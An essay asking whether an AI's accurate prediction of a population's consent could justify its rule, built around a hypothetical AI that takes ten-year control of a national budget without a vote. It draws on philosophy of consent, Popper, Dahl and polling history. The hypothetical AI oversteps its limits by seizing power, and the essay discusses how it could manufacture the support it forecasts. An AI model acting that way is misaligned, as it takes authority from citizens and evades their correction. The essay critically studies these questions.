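# Whether Accurate AI Predictions of Consent Differ from Past Claims to Know the Popular Will

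## What it means to predict a people's consent, and the objection to a ruler doing so for itself

A consent forecast is a dated, numerical prediction of how a named population would vote on a stated question about authority over it. Pollsters make similar predictions before a referendum, and the count shows how accurate they were. The moral difficulty starts when a ruler forecasts support for its own power and acts on the forecast instead of holding the vote. Rulers and parties have often claimed to know what the people wanted without asking them. An AI system could express that claim as a number and support it with accurate past forecasts. Political philosophers have long disagreed about what makes it rightful for some to rule others, but many give a large role to consent or voting. The question here is whether an accurate enough prediction of a vote could justify a ruler's power as the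 vote itself could.

Suppose an AI already runs some public services in a country of 40 million adults. It forecasts that 58 percent would vote to let it set the national budget for ten years, and it takes that power without a vote. If everyone voted, the forecast would mean 23.2 million people in favour and 16.8 million against. If it overestimated support by 8 points, or 3.2 million people, there would be no majority.

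The 58 percent is invented, and recent American polling points the other way. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll that asked slightly more than 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In that poll, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control. Answers vary a good deal with the country and the question, though. *The Perfect Politician*, by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, cites a 2021 survey in which 51 percent of Europeans and more than 75 percent of Chinese respondents supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, compared with 40 percent of Americans and 31 percent of Britons. The example only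 requires that a yes vote be plausible in some country, and these results suggest that it is.

### Given, predicted and hypothetical assent

Given assent is a yes that a person has expressed by voting, signing, speaking or making some other recognised sign. Predicted assent is a forecast that a person, or a share of a population, would say yes if asked. In the example, nobody has given assent, and the AI has only its prediction.

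Consent is assent that changes what others may rightly do to or for the person who gives it. When a patient signs a surgeon's consent form, the surgeon may perform an operation that would otherwise be an assault. If the surgeon gets the signature by a threat, the patient has still assented, but the surgeon has no right to operate.

Hypothetical consent is consent that someone has not given but would give under stated conditions. For example, an unconscious patient would agree to urgent surgery if awake. Predicted assent is a claim about what someone would agree to, and that claim can be mistaken. The AI predicts that if the country voted now, 58 percent would say yes. Even if that is correct, it remains open whether the fact that people would say yes has any of the moral effect of an actual yes.

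A claim is testable if we can tell in advance which observable result would show it to be wrong. "The people are with us" is not testable as it stands, because almost any result is compatible with it, whereas a vote count can show whether "Between 56 and 60 percent will vote yes on Sunday" was right. The AI's forecast could be tested in the same way, but the AI does not hold the vote. It then certifies its own right to rule by treating its judgment that people accept its rule as proof.

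### The objection to self-certification

The objection combines a question about knowledge, why anyone should believe the figure, with a question about authority, why a true figure would entitle the AI to rule. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

The example gives some reasons to doubt that the AI knows the people would consent. The AI made the forecast and stands to gain from it. By taking power at once, it also prevents the only vote count that could have shown the forecast to be wrong. It may have a long record of good forecasts, but if that record comes from ordinary elections, the AI was not a candidate in any of them.

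Even if the AI's record is excellent, it may have influenced the opinion it forecasts. The short online essay *Consent across power differentials* describes a babysitter who wants to respect a child's wishes, but knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. The babysitter can therefore shift any measure of those wishes, even without meaning to. The AI is in a similar position with 40 million adults. If it speeds up benefit payments and shortens hospital queues in the month before the forecast, support may really rise to 58 percent, and the forecast will be accurate about an opinion the AI helped to create. Elected governments time tax cuts in the same way, so the worry is partly one of degree. But the essay counts the ability to predict people in more detail, faster and over longer periods as a form of power, and a system that can closely forecast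 a national vote has a good deal of it. On this argument, the same skill that makes the AI's forecast more believable also makes it easier for the AI to produce the support it predicts.

The question of authority remains even if the 58 percent is exactly right and nobody has manipulated anything. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from being right to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he asks the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone.

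Estlund made the same point in a 2006 online debate in Cato Unbound with the economist Bryan Caplan, against the idea that economists should get more votes because they know best. Estlund thinks this claim fails simply because some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists do know best. However, in *On Bosses* (2006), he allowed that there can be legitimate bosses, and that a majority bosses people too. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us".

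An AI with a consent forecast does not fit neatly on either side of that debate. It claims to know that more people would approve a budget than reject it, not which budget is best, so it appeals to majority approval without waiting for the majority to act. Estlund's appeal to reasonable doubt may also have less force here, because citizens can check forecasts of votes against actual votes but have no similar count for checking claims about wise policy. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, observes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. Predicting a vote is a narrower skill, and it leaves a public record. So the expert/boss fallacy alone does not defeat the AI's claim. But the AI still has to explain why a fact about what people would do should have the same effect as their doing it.

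Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, separates two things that "entitle" also covers. A state is legitimate if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. It has authority if its commands can create duties. In the example, legitimacy concerns whether the AI may collect taxes and close a ministry's accounts under its budget, and authority concerns whether a citizen who refuses to pay does anything wrong. Because legitimacy depends on the process, and the process behind this budget included no vote, a defender of the AI would have to hold that forecasting can itself be a process of the right kind.

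### What the forecast is about

"The people support this" can mean at least three things, and only one of them has a vote to be checked against.

A prediction that a people would consent to a proposal can mean that they would vote for it today, with the information and moods they have. An official can hold that vote and count it.

A prediction of consent can mean that people would choose the proposal if they were fully informed. No fully informed electorate exists, so no vote count can verify such a prediction. Researchers can partly check it by briefing a sample of citizens and polling them again, but somebody has to decide what the briefing contains, and a different briefing may produce a different answer.

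Or it can mean that the proposal is what people "really" will, whatever they say and however well informed they are. This is close to the idea philosophers call positive liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* contrasts liberty as the number of doors open to a person with liberty as going through the right doors for the right reasons. Once others can judge which doors are right for someone, they can overrule that person in the name of that person's own freedom. A no vote then can't refute the claim, because it is taken as a sign that the voters have failed to understand themselves.

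This last idea has modern versions that look more scientific. Lechterman discusses a proposal by the writer Jamie Susskind for "data democracy", in which a central system would supplement or replace votes with the data people generate all day through their travel, purchases, searches and even metabolic rates. Supporters expect such data to give a fuller picture of what citizens want than an occasional ballot does. Lechterman answers that late-night scrolling and impulse buying may reveal people's vices more than what they value and hope to become. The accuracy of the data is also hard to test, because a believer in the data can always say that the ballot was wrong when the two disagree.

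The AI in the example forecasts how people would vote today, and the argument uses "predicting consent" only in that sense. The meaning can easily shift. Suppose the AI forecasts 58 percent support, but the country later insists on a vote and only 44 percent say yes. If the AI accepts that it was wrong by 14 points, it made a testable claim. If it replies that 58 percent of a properly informed public would have agreed, it is now making a different claim, which its record of forecasting actual votes doesn't support.

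Rousseau's general will is what citizens will as members of a body aiming at the common good, and Lenin's vanguard party claimed to understand the workers' interests better than most workers did. Like most of the famous claims to know the popular will, these were not about a vote on a given day, though how far they could be tested is open to argument. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave the classic warning about such claims in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), which traces how rulers have used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress people in the name of liberty. He described a doctrine that lets those with the "highest insight of their time and people" compel the rest to be rational (quoted in TheCollector's *Isaiah Berlin’s Two Concepts of Liberty*).

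### Three verdicts on the example

People who take consent and evidence seriously could still reach different conclusions about the AI and its 58 percent.

One view is that an AI's forecast differs in kind from those past claims because it gives a number that can be checked, whereas a ruler who merely speaks for the people does not. On this view, if the AI's past forecasts have been accurate, citizens have reason to believe the 58 percent, and the old complaint about rulers who cannot be proved wrong does not apply. Some who hold this view would say that this answers the whole objection, while others would concede that the part about authority still needs an answer.

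Others hold that people have to give their consent, however well anyone predicts it. On this view the AI has seized the budget, even if a secret ballot on the same day would have come out at exactly 58 percent, because the 23.2 million people who would have said yes have not said it.

The remaining view is that accurate prediction may sometimes substitute for consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious patient the way the patient would have chosen. People who hold this view could accept a forecast when nobody can be asked, or when a decision is small and easy to undo. But this country could have held a vote, and ten years is a long time to wait to correct its budgets. They would probably rule against the AI here too, but accept that it might have been justified in an emergency lasting a few days.

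### Why the question is live

In November 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

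Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task. Mills (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he thought more automation was clearly desirable in many cases, such as driving and drug design. Axios stood by its original report. Williams (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handing control to AI.

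The example has parts on both sides of Amodei's line, since running a benefits office is a task and setting the national budget for a decade is government. The comparison with cars resembles the AI's case for itself, because in both a good statistical record is the reason for transferring control. But a forecasting record is evidence about what people would answer, so it involves the people themselves, whereas a car's safety record is evidence about how well the car drives.

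The executives were arguing about whether AI should hold such authority, not about using forecasts to get it. But their argument left open how people would consent. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes "handover" as humanity ceding control of its future to a godlike AI, and finds it hard to see where the consent of most people would enter. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that most AI companies know handover is unwanted, have no better plan, and talk about doing something democratic in the hope of working it out later. A prediction that most people would agree is one conceivable way to supply the democratic part, and it would be much cheaper and quicker than a vote.

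In the AI industry, a looser kind of prediction already partly takes the place of consent. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 on what he calls the "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that, according to Ball, people in the industry share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball's complaint is in part that his colleagues have let this expectation decide the matter, even though people can expect an outcome without consenting to it.

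Few authors directly address a ruler that forecasts its own mandate. Lechterman comes close, but the AI rulers in *The Perfect Politician* either work out policy from citizens' data or follow their own judgment about justice, and neither kind bases its right to rule on the predicted result of a single vote. Estlund was writing about policy experts. The literature on hypothetical consent, to which Enoch has also contributed, covers the authority of states, especially in the social contract tradition, but it usually concerns what people would agree to under idealised conditions, not how they would vote on a given day. This report must therefore assemble some of the positions on the AI and its 58 percent from work on consent, democracy and forecasting that was written about other cases.

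## The view that a forecast which can fail differs from past claims

A vote count could disprove the AI's forecast of 58 percent, but not a ruler's claim that the people are truly behind him. People who hold this view think the difference matters morally as well as scientifically. Their best starting point is the work of Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a theory is scientific only if it can be refuted.

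### Popper's criterion

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalls that in Vienna in 1919 he was comparing Einstein's theory of gravitation with Marx's theory of history and the psychology of Freud and Alfred Adler. Admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler found confirmation of their theories everywhere. Popper once told Adler about a child's case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained it without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this case the experience had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

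Popper worried that Adler's theory could fit any case. According to the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it is proving to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and a man who dies trying to save the child is proving that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed an eclipse in 1919 and found the shift, but if it had clearly found none, the theory would have been refuted. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only if it comes from a risky prediction, and that irrefutability is a flaw in a theory.

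Popper treated Marxism somewhat differently from psychoanalysis. In his account, some early Marxist predictions, such as those about the character of the coming revolution, were testable and turned out false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. So a testable claim can become untestable because of how its supporters respond when it fails. An AI's supporters could treat a lost referendum the same way, by blaming a confusing question or a hostile press.

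### What the forecast has to fix in advance

A consent forecast can rule out most of these excuses if the forecaster publishes five details before the vote.

| Detail | In the budget example | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Should the AI set the national budget for ten years?" | Voters would have approved a clearer or milder question |
| Electorate | Adults who cast a valid ballot | The people who stayed at home were on our side |
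| Date | A named Sunday | Support will come later |
| Threshold | More than half of valid votes | 47 percent is a mandate in a divided country |
| Margin of error | 46 to 70 percent yes, with 95 percent confidence | The result was roughly what we expected |

A forecast of consent needs to specify the electorate, because the same vote can produce very different percentages. If 24 million of the country's 40 million adults vote and 58 percent of them say yes, about 13.9 million people have agreed, or 35 percent of adults. If an AI's forecast did not specify the group, it could be judged afterwards against whichever figure made it look better. The margin matters too, because a forecast of "between 20 and 90 percent" would hardly ever fail and would give citizens almost no information. Popper thought that testability comes in degrees and that a theory is better the more it rules out.

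The AI can also state the chance that yes will win. Suppose its errors on similar votes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points, the figure used to calculate the margin in the table. Yes then loses only if the forecast is at least 8 points too high, which happens about 9 percent of the time, so the AI should give yes a roughly 0.9 chance of winning.

Forecasters often grade such probabilities with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if yes wins and 0 if it loses. The score is the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if yes wins and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it loses. Someone who always forecasts 0.5 scores 0.25.

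This scoring rule also penalizes exaggeration. If the real chance of a yes is p and the AI forecasts f, its expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p. An AI that correctly estimates the chance at 0.7 has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports that estimate. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score worsens to 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 0.5.

A single vote cannot show whether a probability was right, since a forecast of 0.9 should fail one time in ten. That is a problem for a strict reading of Popper, but a long series of forecasts largely solves it. If the AI gives yes a 0.9 chance in each of 100 votes, its expected average Brier score is about 0.09. If yes wins only 70 of them, the average is 0.25. The AI would have to specify beforehand how high an average would count as failure.

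The claim "The people truly will it" cannot be given a Brier score, because nobody has specified what result would make it false and so be scored as 0. If the ruler decides how to score the claim after the event and treats every no vote as a misunderstanding, the outcome is always 1 and the ruler's record is perfect.

This view also cannot defend some serious academic proposals, such as the philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij's "modelled democracy". It aims to deal with public ignorance without taking the vote from anyone, by using a statistical model to work out what the public would have preferred if it had known more about politics. No election can check a claim about what a better-informed public would want, so someone who defends the AI's 58 percent because a vote could refute it cannot defend a modelled result in the same way.

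### Why the difference might matter morally

Popper noticed that believers in irrefutable theories explained away disagreement by saying that doubters were protecting their class interest or had repressions that nobody had yet analysed. This reasoning is more dangerous in a government than in a seminar, because a government can take each protest as further proof that the protesters need to be led. Berlin gave much the same warning about rulers who coerce people in the name of those people's own freedom.

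In a consent forecast, by contrast, a no vote counts as a no, whatever the voter's reasons, and enough no votes prove the forecaster wrong. The forecast also includes an estimate of how many voters are opposed, here 42 percent, which rulers who speak for "the people" seldom give. Anyone who can read a vote count can check the forecast, without special insight into history or the national spirit. This seems to be the best argument for the view, because a ruler who makes a testable claim has at least accepted the citizens' own answers as the authority on what they want.

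In an online discussion of consent between unequal parties, one participant applied a similar idea to individuals. The participant would want a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to imagine being each person as accurately as it could, and to correct its model whenever the person behaved differently from it. The superintelligence would then run the model at a scale and power equal to its own and negotiate with it as an equal. Correcting the model to match the person is the reverse of what Adler did with the child.

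Another participant agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that some people are very hard to model, and that what they want may be highly indeterminate. Young children are often like this. The participant also asked how accurate a model would have to be before using it was better than leaving the person alone, but had no answer. Another difficulty is that the superintelligence would be negotiating with its model of the person, not the person. The person can correct the model only by doing something the model did not predict, so people would need to keep making real choices for the corrections to continue.

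### Elected leaders also claim to know

The AI's forecast looks even better when compared with elected politicians' claims about their own support. The political scientist Robert Dahl attacked what he called the myth of the mandate in *The Pseudodemocratization of the American Presidency* (1988), and returned to it in a 1990 article, *Myth of the Presidential Mandate*. He traces the idea to Andrew Jackson, the first American president to claim that his election gave him the people's support for his policies. Woodrow Wilson took it further in 1908, writing that there was "but one national voice in the country", the president's.

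Dahl separates several claims that people confuse when they talk about a mandate. An election gives the winner legal authority and shows which candidate more voters preferred. The claim to a mandate adds that a majority chose the winner because of his policies and want him to carry them out. That may be false, and the vote count cannot show whether it is true, because a ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why.

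Researchers can use opinion surveys to ask voters why they voted as they did. Dahl takes this point from the political scientist Stanley Kelley and concludes that no president before 1940 could have supported a claim to a mandate with the evidence available at the time. The 1940 presidential election was the first that researchers analysed systematically using scientific surveys, and they published the analysis in 1944.

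Surveys offered little evidence that later presidents had mandates for their policies. Lyndon Johnson in 1964 and Richard Nixon in 1972 both won landslides, but in Kelley's analysis no more than 21 percent of respondents gave any one of their major policies as a reason to like the candidate or his party. John F. Kennedy won less than half the popular vote in 1960 and maintained that a margin of one vote would still be a mandate. After Ronald Reagan won just under 51 percent in 1980, the vice-president-elect announced a mandate for peace, prosperity and hope, among other things. Surveys suggested that many of Reagan's voters cared more about removing Jimmy Carter.

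A scored forecast of a vote on one stated question is a clear improvement on these claims. A president who claimed public backing for a tax cut could be required to publish a forecast of how a referendum on it would go, made by a forecaster with a known record. This would give voters better evidence than the winner's own account of why he won.

But Dahl's argument supports the AI's case less than it appears to. He thought winning an election gives a president legitimate authority to pursue policies by constitutional means, and Kennedy had that authority whether or not he had a mandate. Dahl also denied that any elected leader is "uniquely privileged to say what an election means". If winning a vote does not entitle a president to certify what the voters wanted, it is hard to see why an AI that has not held a vote would be entitled to do so.

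In *The Pulse of Democracy* (1940), George Gallup and Saul Forbes Rae argued that regular polls would tell representatives what the public wanted between elections, and would expose politicians and pressure groups who falsely claimed to speak for it. Gallup had already tested his method publicly in 1936, when he forecast that Franklin Roosevelt would beat Alf Landon. Literary Digest forecast a Landon win from more than two million returned ballots. Gallup used a much smaller sample, and Roosevelt won by a landslide. In 1948 Gallup forecast that Thomas Dewey would beat Harry Truman, and the election result publicly showed that he was wrong.

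Gallup and Rae wanted polls to be a check on leaders, which works better when the pollster and the leader are different people. A president cannot easily alter Gallup's figures, but the AI in the example both produces the figure and takes the power. Gallup's interviewers also questioned actual people, whereas an AI might forecast a vote on its own powers from old data without asking anyone about them.

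### Computing the vote, from Multivac to Simile

On election night in 1952, the UNIVAC computer correctly predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would win the US presidential election. This probably gave Isaac Asimov the idea for his 1955 short story "Franchise". The story is set in 2008, when a computer called Multivac picks one man, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, and questions him. It combines his answers with other data to work out the result of an election that is never held. Muller worries at first that people will blame him for the result. Although nobody has voted, including him, he ends up proud that Americans have "exercised once again their free, untrammeled franchise".

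Multivac's claim is close to the AI's because it is about how people would vote, and a real election could in principle show it to be wrong. But the country has stopped holding elections, so Multivac could be wrong repeatedly without anyone finding out.

A real company, the Simulmatics Corporation, attempted something more modest a few years later. Ed Greenfield, an advertising man, founded it in 1959, and it worked for Kennedy's 1960 campaign. Its program divided voters into 480 types, such as working-class white Protestant women in northern cities, and predicted how each type would react to positions Kennedy might take. The company used the results to argue that speaking up for civil rights would help him win. The historian Jill Lepore thinks most of what the program produced was common sense.

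Kennedy still had to win the election, so there were real results to compare with the simulation. *Election Simulation* (1965) reports correlations and average errors across the states, and suggests that computer simulation might change the election itself as an institution. Simulmatics also worked for the Pentagon in South Vietnam, where its researchers studied villagers' sympathies, hoping to design better propaganda. The company was trying to predict opinion to change it, much as the AI might if it improved public services just before forecasting its own support.

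In *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, an essay from the early 1960s, the CIA officer Orrin Clotworthy proposed to "bypass the voter". Analysts would identify the factors behind people's votes, perhaps refrigerator sales or bullfight attendance, and feed the data into a computer that could report a country's mood at any moment. Clotworthy compared individuals to gas molecules, which move erratically one by one but predictably in large numbers. He also imagined storing a foreign leader's experiences and reactions in an electronic "stand-in brain", and would not have bet against one existing by 2000.

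Clotworthy wanted to keep elections. He called them buoys that keep the analyst on course, because each one shows how far off the last estimate was. He also saw that a good predictor may work only while it is secret. If the CIA found that Marshal Tito became less popular as Yugoslavs drank more plum brandy, and Tito learned of it, he could publish false brandy figures. An AI that governs a country would be in both the CIA's position and Tito's, because it would make the forecast and could also alter the data behind it.

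There were other such schemes. McKelvey's 2026 history *SimPolitics* describes the programmers, consultants, academics and peace activists who built political simulations from the 1960s to the late 1980s, some to win campaigns and others to predict coups.

The best-funded recent version comes from Simile, a start-up in Palo Alto. Dina (2026) reports in *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* that investors valued it at $2 billion in July 2026. It sells what it calls agentic twins, AI stand-ins for real consumers that companies can survey. CVS Health used 400,000 of them to study how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile reports its own accuracy as 85 to 99 percent and says it aims to model all eight billion people on earth. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, has ambitions beyond market research. In *Simulating Humans at Scale*, an interview published by the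 venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he says that advanced societies in science fiction always have "some version of simulations that really help guide the society".

The Canton of Geneva's *Live testing of ideas (future)*, a proposal on a Swiss public consultation site, would bring such models into government. It describes a future in which each citizen has a digital twin, an AI model that votes exactly as that person would. Leaders could consult the twins at any time, for example to compare plans for a new district before proposing one. A public body would develop the AI. Switzerland would be a good place to test this, because its citizens vote on referendum questions several times a year and each result would show how accurately the twins had predicted it.

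Even a twin that only answers surveys raises a question of consent. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that such agents hold sensitive data and can mimic individuals, and it calls for monitoring and consent mechanisms. A government that used twins to forecast its people's consent would first need consent from the people themselves to build the twins.

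### What the view still has to show

The argument works only if somebody runs the test. Popper thought it was not enough that a theory could fail in principle, and said that confirming evidence should count only when it comes from a serious attempt to refute the theory. In the example, the AI takes over the budget without a vote, so its most important forecast never faces such an attempt. Someone independent of the AI would have to choose the wording, hold at least some of the votes and publish the scores, including the bad ones. Popper opened his lecture with a line from Trollope about a Mr. Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was doing his best to make them happen. An AI that can influence opinion needs watching because it could also make its own predictions come true.

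Defenders of the view must also show that passing the test gives the AI a right to rule. Popper's criterion cannot establish that right. He said he was asking only when a theory counts as scientific, not when it is true or acceptable, and a scientific claim may well be false. A long run of good scores would give people reason to believe the forecast, but belief in a forecast does not normally put anyone in office. Even if a pollster had called every election correctly for fifty years, the candidate ahead in the final poll would not take office until the votes had been counted.

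A defender could answer that we wait for the count only because polls are sometimes wrong. On this view, a vote is just an instrument for finding out what people want, and a more accurate or cheaper instrument could replace it. Dahl listed conferring authority and conveying information as separate functions of an election. The defender has to show that an election's authority comes entirely from the information it conveys.

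## The view that consent has to be given, however well it is predicted

People who hold that citizens must give their consent think that a citizen gives it by voting yes on the AI's budget powers, much as she would by signing a lease, and that the AI's rights depend on her doing so. Since a forecast is only a claim about what she would do, they deny that an election's authority comes entirely from the information it conveys.

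### Consent as a power that someone has to use

A normative power is the ability to change rights and duties by an act intended to change them, such as promising or consenting. Stone (2020), in *Normative Uncertainty, Normative Powers, and Limits on Freedom of Contract*, stresses that the change is the purpose of the act. A person who promises a friend a lift to the airport is trying to create a duty, whereas a person who moves abroad may acquire a duty to pay foreign taxes, usually as a by-product of moving for work or family.

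Consent usually removes a duty, as when the owner of a mug lets someone borrow it. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, notes that taking the mug could also be right for other reasons, such as needing it to save a life. But when the only question is whether the owner allows it, the borrower needs the owner's permission.

By voting yes, the voters in the budget example would use one power to create another, the AI's power to decide how much tax people owe. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a similar case in which someone accepts an arbitrator's authority and so enables the arbitrator to create duties for her. He adds that powers have their usual effect only when somebody exercises them. A woman who could sell her house but never does still owns it, even if her neighbours are sure she would have taken a good offer.

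### Dworkin on contracts that nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this point in *The Original Position*, his 1973 criticism of John Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin supposes that they would choose the principles Rawls favoured, but argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", so their agreement would not by itself bind anyone now.

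Suppose two people are playing poker and find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to cancel the hand, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player can say that the other would have agreed to a rule cancelling such hands if they had discussed it beforehand. Dworkin thinks this is just a way of saying that the rule is fair and sensible, so the hypothetical agreement gives the winning player no further reason to accept it.

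The reason someone would have agreed also matters. If the player would have accepted the rule only because he badly wanted a game, he can admit that and still say he is lucky nobody raised the matter. Similarly, some of the AI's 58 percent might vote yes only because they feared that the AI would otherwise stop running the hospitals. They would then have reason to be glad that it never asked them.

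Dworkin also describes a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was valuable, and argues that no court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. The same objection applies to the AI's forecast as time passes, because the AI would use a prediction of how people would vote today to justify budgets for ten years. A real vote can bind people to a bad bargain, as a signed contract can, but if nobody voted, a citizen who has changed her mind by the sixth year never made a decision that could bind her.

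But Dworkin makes a concession that helps the AI's case. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and the man would agree to a transfusion if asked, Dworkin thinks the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he was already disposed to agree at the time. On the day it takes power, the AI could claim the same about the 23.2 million people who would have voted yes, but not about the 16.8 million who would have voted no. The AI also could have asked people for their consent, whereas the doctor could not ask the unconscious man.

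Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, calls the complaint that hypothetical consent cannot create obligations the "standard indictment", because so many philosophers accept it. She argues that it does not undermine theories that use imagined agreement to work out basic moral rules. The duty not to hurt people, for example, does not depend on anyone having agreed to it. The complaint has more force where actual agreement would normally matter, and authority over a national budget looks like such a case. Stark also separates hypothetical consent from tacit consent, which people actually give by their conduct, for example by accepting benefits. If the AI argued that citizens had accepted its rule by using its benefits office, its forecast would not support that claim, because the claim is about what citizens had actually done.

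### Enoch's two worries

Enoch wants to rescue hypothetical consent where he can, which makes his rejection of it in politics more telling. He begins with two worries.

One argument is that hypothetical consent cannot substitute for actual consent, just as a runner who would have won in other conditions does not get the medal.

The other worry is that hypothetical consent does no work. Enoch sets this out as the Transitivity Argument, which goes as follows for an unconscious patient who needs blood:

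1. The transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of her reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. He compares the patient's case to explanation in science. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same effect on an organism, the best explanation of the effect is that the substance is soluble, even though it is soluble because of its structure. Similarly, the patient might agree because she fears death, loves life or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may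 go ahead whatever her reason, what matters is that she would agree.

The AI's forecast withstands this second worry quite well. Some people would vote yes to shorten hospital queues and others because they distrust politicians, but a referendum counts all their votes alike. Enoch thinks the worry is more serious for theories about what people would accept if they were rational, because asking what a rational person would agree to may already amount to asking what there is good reason to do. The forecast doesn't assume that voters are rational, but its defenders still have to explain how a vote that nobody cast can substitute for a real one.

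### The patients and the salt

Enoch answers the worry about substitutes by asking why people want the original. Imaginary water can't replace real water because people want water to quench their thirst. Likewise, whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on what actual consent is for. He examines this using five patients who will die without a transfusion, two of whom are Christian Scientists whose religion, in his example, forbids transfusions.

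| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | Verdict on giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses on religious grounds | Unsure, but the most troubling case |
| Conscious and afraid of needles | Refuses out of fear | Unsure, but less troubling |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse on religious grounds | Unsure, and still troubling |
| Unconscious and afraid of needles | Would refuse out of fear | Permissible |
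| Unconscious with no objection | Would agree | Permissible |

A perfect predictor would give the same answer for the two unconscious patients who would refuse, yet Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the one who fears needles and should hesitate to treat the other, a Christian Scientist. He explains the difference by how deep each refusal goes. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide her, so treating her against it is an attack on who she is, whereas the other patient may wish to be rid of his fear. Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, roughly the idea that people's lives should go in line with their own deep commitments.

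Enoch admits that some cases are hard. A committed Christian Scientist might be weak-willed enough that, if he woke up and faced death, he would ask for a blood transfusion despite his commitments. Enoch does not know what the doctor should do then, but suspects that both the patient's commitments and his predicted answer count.

Enoch calls the other value sovereignty, meaning having the final say over one's own affairs. He imagines that his daughter, worried about his health, will not pass him the salt. He understands the risk and insists. If she still refuses, she wrongs him because the decision about his own dinner is his to make, even though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments.

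Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes secure nonalienation but can never secure sovereignty. When a decision belongs to someone, what she would have decided under other conditions cannot replace what she actually decides. He applies this to sex, where people care so much about having the last say that no prediction that someone would consent can make up for her refusal.

### What the AI's forecast leaves out

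Enoch thinks both values matter in politics, but he is especially confident about sovereignty. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in a regime's favour, but says that a regime whose people have no say "is still very much a dictatorship". He calls it hopeless to try to base political authority on hypothetical consent.

The AI cannot easily appeal to nonalienation either, because its forecast does not show whether its rule fits people's deep commitments. The 58 percent predicted to say yes could include people who would answer out of boredom as well as people who would answer from lifelong conviction. The AI would have to separate the shallow answers from the deep ones, and no vote count could check whether it had done so correctly. It would then lose the main advantage of its forecast, which is that a vote could prove it wrong. Enoch himself warns that we may not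 want a state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments.

His argument about sovereignty has gaps, though. In the salt case, the father has asked for the salt, so his daughter overrides a decision he has made. The citizens in the budget example have made no decision, and most of them would agree with the AI. A closer parallel would be a daughter who knows that her father would agree to give up salt and clears it away before he sits down. This seems presumptuous, since she could have asked him when he came in, but it is a milder wrong than refusing his request.

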